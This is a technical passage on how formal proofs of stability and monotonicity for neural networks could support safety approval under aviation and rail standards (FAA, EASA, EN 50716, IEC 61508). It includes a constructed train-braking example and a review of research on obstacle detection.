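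The Issue Paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum performance standards for equipment. It records agreement on how to show compliance, so it is not evidence that the FAA has approved a finished product. It also sets no precedent for functions whose failure would be severe, because the partners chose a low-risk function.

The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of a trained model: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and data completeness. It defines sensitivity as "the change in the output with respect to an input perturbation", so a stability limit is a requirement on sensitivity in the FAA's sense. ISO/IEC uses "sensitivity" for the response to informative changes, where a larger response can be desirable. An application that cites both should define the term.

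The FAA wants evidence that the deployed system meets these requirements, and is concerned that the draft joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, concentrates on the development process. A stability proof on the installed software is evidence of this kind. Of EASA's objectives, LM-11 fits this approach least, because its analysis concerns other models that the training process might have produced.

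The Overarching Properties are a third approach, which came out of an FAA-sponsored initiative. Instead of satisfying a long list of process objectives, applicants would show that a product has three properties. Tan notes that the report presenting these properties is not official guidance.

- Intent means that the defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people want from the product.
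- Correctness means that the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect.

A monotonicity proof supports correctness by showing that the network meets the requirement, but it does not support intent, because if the developers have confused headwind with tailwind, the proof will succeed for the wrong direction. Innocuity is difficult to apply to a learned model because engineers cannot identify which weights produce behaviour beyond the requirements. They can instead use stability and monotonicity to limit what the network does at inputs for which they specified no exact output. This is probably the most natural use of the two properties in any of the three approaches, but it has no official standing yet.

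### The rules in autumn 2026

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, leaves aviation and rail largely to their own laws. Most of the Act does not apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section B of its Annex I. Instead, the Act amends those laws so that the EU must take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it adopts rules for AI safety components. Article 108 does this for aviation and Article 106 for the directive on rail interoperability. The Section 2 requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but they set no limit on how much an output may change and do not mention monotonicity.

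EASA has to turn these requirements into detailed rules, and it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness and should maintain the current level of safety. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as technology-independent, which would leave applicants to set their own stability limits. AVweb reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

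EASA can approve products before these rules exist, by setting special conditions for a project or recording the agreed approach in a Certification Review Item. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists the agency's guidance, proposals and research, but no approved product.

Industry is drafting ED-324/ARP6983, a standard that could do for learned components what DO-178C does for conventional software. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. By October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and use cases are due by June 2027. Even before this delay, EASA was worried that the standard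 would come too late to support its rulemaking.

The draft covers models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It applies up to level C and leaves out human factors and information security, which separate reports will address. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers cannot confirm that the implemented model matches the trained one by checking software and hardware items individually, so they have to check after integration. For example, if one item rounds the inputs and another rounds the sums, each might work as specified while their combination reverses the order of two predictions.

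SAE International and EUROCAE also say that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A qualified model may still have open problem reports, which document known defects. An applicant could perhaps use such a report to describe a small region where the model violates monotonicity and explain why the violations are acceptable. The draft's slides do not discuss this case.

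### Whether a proof can justify a high assurance level

Components whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous normally need assurance level A or B. EASA will initially not accept learned components at these levels, and the committee drafting ED-324/ARP6983 has not agreed on guidance for them. SAE International and EUROCAE say the limit protects against the uncertainties of a new technology. It is unclear whether proofs could remove enough of that uncertainty.

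Testing alone cannot show that a component meets the limit for catastrophic failure conditions, which may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. To show this rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on a single aircraft. Proofs do not require these test hours, and DO-333 already lets applicants use proofs for conventional software at level A.

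The main objection is that stability and monotonicity only partly specify what a network must do. If a network can satisfy both and still cause an accident, the proofs do not justify level A, however reliable the tool is. Whether this objection holds depends on the function.

For a braking-distance surrogate, the hazard might be an estimate more than 50 m too short. Suppose engineers prove that, over the whole domain, the network never falls more than 10 m below the reference model and a speed error of 1 m/s never changes its output by more than 40 m. Then no estimate can be more than 50 m too short, as long as the reference model is right and the speed sensor's error stays within 1 m/s. Engineers must still check the reference model, the sensor, the proof tool and the installed software, but they have established ways to do so. A similar argument applies to the hybrid collision-avoidance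 design, because its networks run only where a proof shows that they agree with the approved table.

For a camera that detects No Entry signs, engineers have no formula that defines when a sign is present. They can prove that small changes to a particular image do not change the result, but they still have to use testing to estimate the probability of missing a real sign. Proofs therefore give little support for a high assurance level here. A blanket limit at level C is easy to administer, but it treats these two functions alike.

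The alternative is to protect the aircraft from the network's errors. Tan cites Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who argue that the system architecture should compensate for a component that engineers can assure only weakly, for example with a strongly assured guard that checks its output. ARP4754 permits a level A function to combine a level A part with independent parts at level C, so a network at level C would stay within the current limit. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that being part of a larger system does not by itself lower a learned component's level, so the reduction would have to depend on the guard's independence from the network.

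A guard works well if checking an answer is easier than calculating it, which is not the case for stopping distance. Suppose the true deceleration is 2.5 m/s², so a stop from 70 m/s takes 980 m. A guard could reject any estimate shorter than the best possible braking allows. At 3 m/s², that limit is 817 m, so an estimate of 820 m would pass even though it is 160 m too short. A guard that assumed poor braking of 2 m/s² would require at least 1,225 m, which would be safe but would reject every accurate estimate. Without a proof about the network itself, the designers have to choose between a guard that misses dangerous errors and one that makes the network useless.

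## Using the evidence in a rail or industrial approval

A rail manufacturer would present a proof of stability or monotonicity in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The European standard for rail software highly recommends formal proof for the most critical software, but advises against machine learning at every safety integrity level. An applicant therefore has to convince an independent assessor that a learned component supported by a formal proof is acceptable.

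### From hazards to an approved safety case

EN 50126 covers the whole life of a rail system. Its first part, *Railway applications* (2024), defines a process for managing reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. According to NEK (2017), Norway's electrical standards body, the second part provides methods for deriving safety requirements, dividing them among subsystems and assigning safety integrity levels (SILs) to electronic functions.

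Engineers begin with a tolerable rate for each hazard. *Railway applications*, an older guide to allocating integrity requirements, describes how they then divide this rate among the functions that could cause the hazard and look up each function's SIL in a table. SIL 4, the strictest, corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and each lower level permits ten times as many as the level above. The lowest category, below SIL 1, is Basic Integrity.

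The EU's common safety method for risk assessment, Regulation 402/2013, applies when a company makes a significant change to the railway. The company must show that the risk from each hazard is acceptable. It can follow recognised codes of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. A comparison could suit a neural-network surrogate for an existing braking calculation. If that calculation qualifies as the similar system, a proof that the network never predicts a shorter stopping distance than the calculation does shows that the network is no worse in that respect. Codes of practice are less promising, because the one for software advises against machine learning.

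EN 50129 determines what evidence the safety case for signalling electronics must contain. The new edition, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), came out in May 2026. CENELEC's list of main changes covers tools, cybersecurity, qualification tests and insulation, but does not mention AI. Countries have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards. Estonia has already withdrawn the 2018 edition, but EVS's *Railway applications* (2018), the Estonian catalogue entry for that edition, notes that compliance with it still counts under EU rail law. A safety case should therefore name the edition it follows.

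An independent safety assessor examines the safety case, and the common safety method also requires a report from an independent assessment body. The EU Agency for Railways or a national authority then decides whether the system may enter service. The CENELEC standard EN 50129 does not define an approval process for these authorities.

### Machine learning and formal proof in EN 50716

EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), replaces EN 50128 for rail software and EN 50657 for software on trains. Countries must withdraw conflicting standards by 30 October 2026. Like its predecessors, EN 50716 grades techniques by integrity level.

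| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Formal methods for modelling | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof about a software component | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof that configuration data are correct | No recommendation | No recommendation | Highly recommended |
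| Dynamic analysis and testing of a component | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |

An applicant may use a technique marked "not recommended", but has to give the reasons in the Software Quality Assurance Plan or a document it refers to. The main drawback is uncertainty about whether the assessor will accept the choice. CENELEC lists approved combinations of techniques for several tasks. An assessor must accept these if the developers have applied them correctly, but may reject any other combination.

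The two approved combinations for checking a component at SIL 3 or 4 both include dynamic testing and a measurement of code coverage. One adds formal proof and the other adds static analysis. A proof therefore does not replace any of the testing, although it can in aviation under DO-333. Code coverage reveals little about a neural network in either rail or aviation, but CENELEC allows other coverage criteria if the applicant can justify them. The share of the operating domain that a proof covers would be a sensible criterion.

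An informative annex explains the reservations about machine learning by describing four problems that CENELEC was not yet confident anyone could solve. Stability and monotonicity help with some of these problems.

| Problem | What a proof of stability or monotonicity contributes |
|---|---|
| Making the training data complete and accurate | Nothing directly |
| Verifying the trained software | Covers inputs that no test has reached |
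| Checking that the model "has learned the correct function" | Excludes functions that jump or move in the wrong direction |
| Adversarial inputs, and correlations that are not causes | Limits the effect of small input changes, but does not show that a relation is causal |

CENELEC's explanation of the second problem is too pessimistic for small networks. CENELEC describes the structure of trained software as "not visible/analysable", which would prevent developers from supplementing tests with static analysis. The published analyses of the aircraft braking-distance and ACAS Xu networks are counterexamples that an applicant could cite in the quality assurance plan. CENELEC's description is still mostly accurate for a large network that processes camera images.

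An applicant would have a weak case for avoiding the advice against machine learning by classing a network's weights as configuration data. The annex treats the result of training as software, and expects the overall software to reach the integrity level that the function requires. The applicant's argument would rest on EN 50716's separate rules for generic software that a supplier adapts to each site with data, since a network's code also stays the same while its weights change.

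The standard puts most provers in tool class T2, below the code generators in T3, and lets applicants use diverse tools to reduce the evidence needed for each. This is a reason to check a proof with a second verification tool. Applicants also need to be careful with the word "robustness", because EN 50716 defines it as the ability "to detect and handle abnormal situations", which a stability proof does not show.

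CENELEC is revising the guidance. Its draft amendment from April 2026, *Railway Applications* (2026), explains how developers may use AI tools, including generative AI, and rewrites the annex. The draft introduces no new technical requirements, so the advice against machine learning at SIL 1 to 4 will probably stay. It was open for comment until 26 June 2026, and CENELEC plans to publish the amendment in April 2027.

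### IEC 61508 and the ISO/IEC drafts

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems and the source of the safety integrity levels. Manufacturers of industrial machinery and process plants use it directly or through a standard for their sector. For signalling, CENELEC describes EN 50126, EN 50716 and EN 50129 as the rail equivalent, so a supplier who complies with them does not also have to show compliance with IEC 61508.

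The software part of IEC 61508's 2010 edition recommends formal proof at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4. Its entry on artificial intelligence covers fault correction during operation and advises against that use from SIL 2 upwards. Estimating a temperature or a distance with a trained network is a different use.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2024) describes properties, risk factors, methods and processes for three uses of AI. An industrial furnace that must never exceed 900 °C can illustrate all three.

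- AI works inside the safety function. A network estimates the temperature at a point where no sensor survives, and a switch cuts the heating if the estimate reaches 900 °C.
- A conventional safety function protects equipment that AI controls. A network regulates the heating, while a separate sensor and relay cut the power at 900 °C.
- Developers use AI to design the safety function, for example to draft the code for the switch.

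A monotonicity proof matters most in the first case. If the estimate fell as heating power rose, with cooling unchanged, the switch might never act. In the second case, the relay does not depend on the network, so a proof would add little to safety, although it might prevent unnecessary shutdowns. Where a simple sensor is enough, the second design is easier to approve.

A technical report provides information but contains no requirements. ISO/IEC is turning this one into a technical specification, TS 22440, in three parts. Work on the first part, which contains the requirements, started in May 2024, according to its ISO/IEC entry, *Artificial intelligence*. The second part, described in ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, contains guidance on the same three uses. The guidance applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, and it includes details specific to machine learning. The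 third part contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change considerably, so an applicant should not base a safety case on its wording.

### From hazard to claim: a constructed braking example

The following example is a construction with invented figures. A train runs at up to 40 m/s (144 km/h), and its on-board computer applies the brakes when the predicted stopping distance reaches the distance to the point where the train must stop. The brakes alone slow the train by 0.8 m/s². On a downhill gradient *i*, gravity offsets part of this, so the approved reference calculation is

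*d* = *v*² / (2 · (0.8 − 9.81 · *i*))

At 40 m/s, the train needs 1,000 m to stop on level track and 1,325 m on a 2% downhill gradient. Stopping distance increases with speed and downhill gradient as long as the braking force exceeds the pull of gravity down the slope, so both monotonicity requirements match the physics.

The hazard is that the train passes the stopping point because the prediction was too short. Suppose the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the engineers allot 4 × 10⁻⁸ of it to the braking function, which makes the function SIL 3. The track layout provides 100 m of clear track beyond the stopping point. The engineers set three requirements for the network, for speeds up to 40 m/s and gradients from 2% uphill to 2% downhill:

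1. The prediction never falls as speed or downhill gradient rises.
2. The prediction is never more than 15 m below the reference calculation.
3. A change of 0.1 m/s in the speed reading changes the prediction by at most 10 m.

The first requirement lets the engineers prove the second by checking one corner of each box, as in the method for training a network never to underestimate. With boxes 0.5 m/s wide in speed and 0.1 percentage points wide in gradient, this takes 3,200 comparisons. In the box with the highest speeds and steepest descents, the longest reference distance is 1,325 m, so the network must predict at least 1,310 m at that box's lowest speed and gentlest descent.

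The engineers then add the effect of wrong readings. The speed reading may be 0.5 m/s too low, and the track database may give a gradient 0.2 percentage points too gentle. When the computer receives 40 m/s and 2%, the true stopping distance could be 1,404 m, which is 79 m more than the reference calculation gives for those readings. With the 15 m from the second requirement, the prediction is at most 94 m too short, which is within the 100 m reserve.

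The third requirement addresses a different hazard, which is that standing passengers could fall if the brakes switch on and off repeatedly. The computer releases the brakes only when the prediction is more than 10 m below the available distance. Noise of up to 0.1 m/s in the speed reading cannot make the computer release brakes it has just applied.

The table shows where each piece of the argument would go.

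| Step | Content in the example | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The train passes the stopping point because the prediction is too short | Hazard log |
| Target | At most 4 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, SIL 3 | Safety requirements specification |
| Component requirements | The three requirements and their domain | Software requirements specification |
| Reasons for using machine learning | Why a network is necessary, and how the proofs answer CENELEC's four problems | Software Quality Assurance Plan |
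| Proof | No violating pair for the installed weights and arithmetic, and 3,200 successful comparisons | Software verification reports |
| Conditions of use | Gradients up to 2%; rails that allow braking at 0.8 m/s² | Safety-related application conditions |
| Claim | Under these conditions, the prediction is at most 94 m too short | Technical safety report |

Much of the safety argument depends on the conditions of use. Wet leaves on the rails can reduce braking below 0.8 m/s², and none of the proofs covers that case. The engineers must handle it another way, for example by lowering the speed limit in autumn. The target of 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour still has to cover random hardware faults and speed readings that are wrong by more than 0.5 m/s.

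EN 50129 distinguishes generic safety cases from those for a specific application. The manufacturer could put the proof in a generic case and reuse it on many lines. The specific case for each line has to show that the proof's conditions hold there. On a line with a 2.5% descent, the reference distance from 40 m/s is 1,442 m. The proof does not apply to that line because the gradient is outside its domain. The manufacturer would have to extend the domain and repeat the proof, or use another calculation for the line.

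An assessor would also ask why this train needs a network at all. With two inputs there is no good reason, because the computer could evaluate the formula directly. A network makes sense only if the reference calculation is too slow to run on board, perhaps because it models the brakes of every carriage and the gradient under each. But such a calculation would have more inputs, and eight inputs with 40 intervals each would produce more than six trillion boxes. The engineers would then have to replace the simple comparisons with calculated bounds on the difference between the network and the reference.

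### Obstacle detection

Most of the rail research on learned safety functions concerns cameras, because a driverless train must take over the driver's job of looking ahead. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), Jan Peleska, Anne Haxthausen and a colleague consider obstacle detection the most important safety-relevant function that relies on AI in driverless freight trains.

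Monotonicity is hard to state for such a detector. Its inputs are pixels, and there is no general rule for whether a brighter pixel should make an obstacle more or less likely. A person in dark clothes stands out against snow but not against a tunnel wall. An engineer could instead use distance and require that an obstacle never become harder to detect as the train approaches, but a bridge pillar can hide an obstacle that was visible from further away. Distance is also a property of the scene rather than of the network's input, so a proof would need a trusted model of how scenes become images.

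Local stability is easier to specify, but too much of it is undesirable in rail. The freight-train study points out that trains have to associate obstacles with their own track. If each pixel covers 10 cm at a distance of 400 m, a person who steps one metre sideways onto the track moves only ten pixels in the image, but the detector's output has to change. A requirement that the output stay the same under ten-pixel shifts would rule out the correct response.

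The German project safe.trAIn has worked on assuring the safety of a driverless regional train. According to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), its aims include development guidelines and a safety argument for AI-based obstacle detection that fits the rail approval process. When the paper appeared, no safety standard described how to develop or assure safety-critical machine learning.

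*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies a method for building such an argument to one component of the train, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. The method starts from known weaknesses of AI, in this case inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic data and lack of robustness. For each weakness, engineers set goals, derive verifiable requirements and apply methods that produce evidence. To address lack of robustness, they could require that darkening the image by up to 20% never removes a pixel in the centre of the track from the marked area, and a local stability proof could serve as evidence. The argument depends on the list of weaknesses being complete, because engineers collect evidence only for those on the list.

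The freight-train study proposes a method for verifying neural networks that classify images, and combines redundant detection channels so that the system can still detect an obstacle that one channel misses. The reduction in risk comes from statistical independence between the channels. Suppose each of two channels misses one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million cases. But if a tenth of each channel's misses occur in fog that blinds both, they jointly miss about one in 10,000, 100 times as many. A stability proof for each network would not reveal this dependence, so the channels need different kinds of sensors as well as different networks.

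Signs and signals are easier to handle because railways define their shapes and colours. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) uses these definitions to check a network's detections at run time, and finds the approach promising for safety-critical classes with a formal definition. It leaves obstacles, which lack one, to future work.

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) simulates a train with similar checks around a signal detector. One version adds a shield that has the expected signal locations and stops the train if the detector finds no signal at one of them. The three configurations with this shield were safe in 63.0% to 82.8% of runs. A configuration without the shield or the run-time checks was safe in 100% of runs, but only because the detector often reported stop signals that did not exist. The train halted at the first one and made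 no progress. The study therefore also measures how far the train travels, and an assessor should ask for the same figure when a supplier reports a safety rate for a driverless train.

### Rail and aviation compared

The two sectors would treat the same proof differently.

| | Aviation | Rail |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence | The authority, which agrees the method with the applicant | An independent assessor; the authority then authorises the system |
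| Learned components | EASA initially excludes levels A and B | Not recommended at SIL 1 to 4, but an applicant can justify them |
| Credit for a proof | Can replace some reviews and tests | Part of an approved combination that also includes tests |
| What sets the rigour of development | The severity of a failure | The tolerable rate of dangerous failures |

On paper, rail is stricter than aviation for low-risk functions and more permissive for the most critical ones. Both SIL 1 and SIL 4 applications need a written justification for using machine learning, and EN 50716 sets no absolute limit at SIL 4. In practice, an assessor will probably demand far more at SIL 4.

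Rail has a numerical target similar to aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Under a 2015 amendment to the EU's common safety method, a rail company need not reduce a risk further once it has shown that failures that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident occur at most once per billion operating hours. In both sectors, a learned model's error rate has to fit within the target unless a proof rules the error out.

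Rail also has an advantage when the network cannot give a reliable answer, because a train can usually stop. Designers can have the system withhold its prediction and apply the brakes in the parts of the domain where a proof failed. An aircraft that is already landing does not have this option. However, stopping causes delays and is not always safe, for example in a tunnel during a fire.

A proof about a network is mathematically valid in any sector if the weights, arithmetic and input ranges are the same. If a manufacturer wanted to use an aircraft bearing-life estimator on a train axle, the proof would still be valid, but wheels crossing rail joints may produce vibration outside the ranges it covers. The hazard analysis would also differ, because an axle bearing that fails at speed can derail the train. The manufacturer could reuse the test cases that qualified the proof tool for aviation,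 if the rail assessor accepts them.

Approval itself does not carry over from one sector to another. European railways aim to accept each other's safety approvals, but CENELEC limits this cross-acceptance to generic products and generic applications. General-purpose and industrial equipment can be used in a signalling system only under EN 50129's rules for pre-existing items, so a supplier with an IEC 61508 certificate would still have to show that the proof's assumptions hold on the railway.
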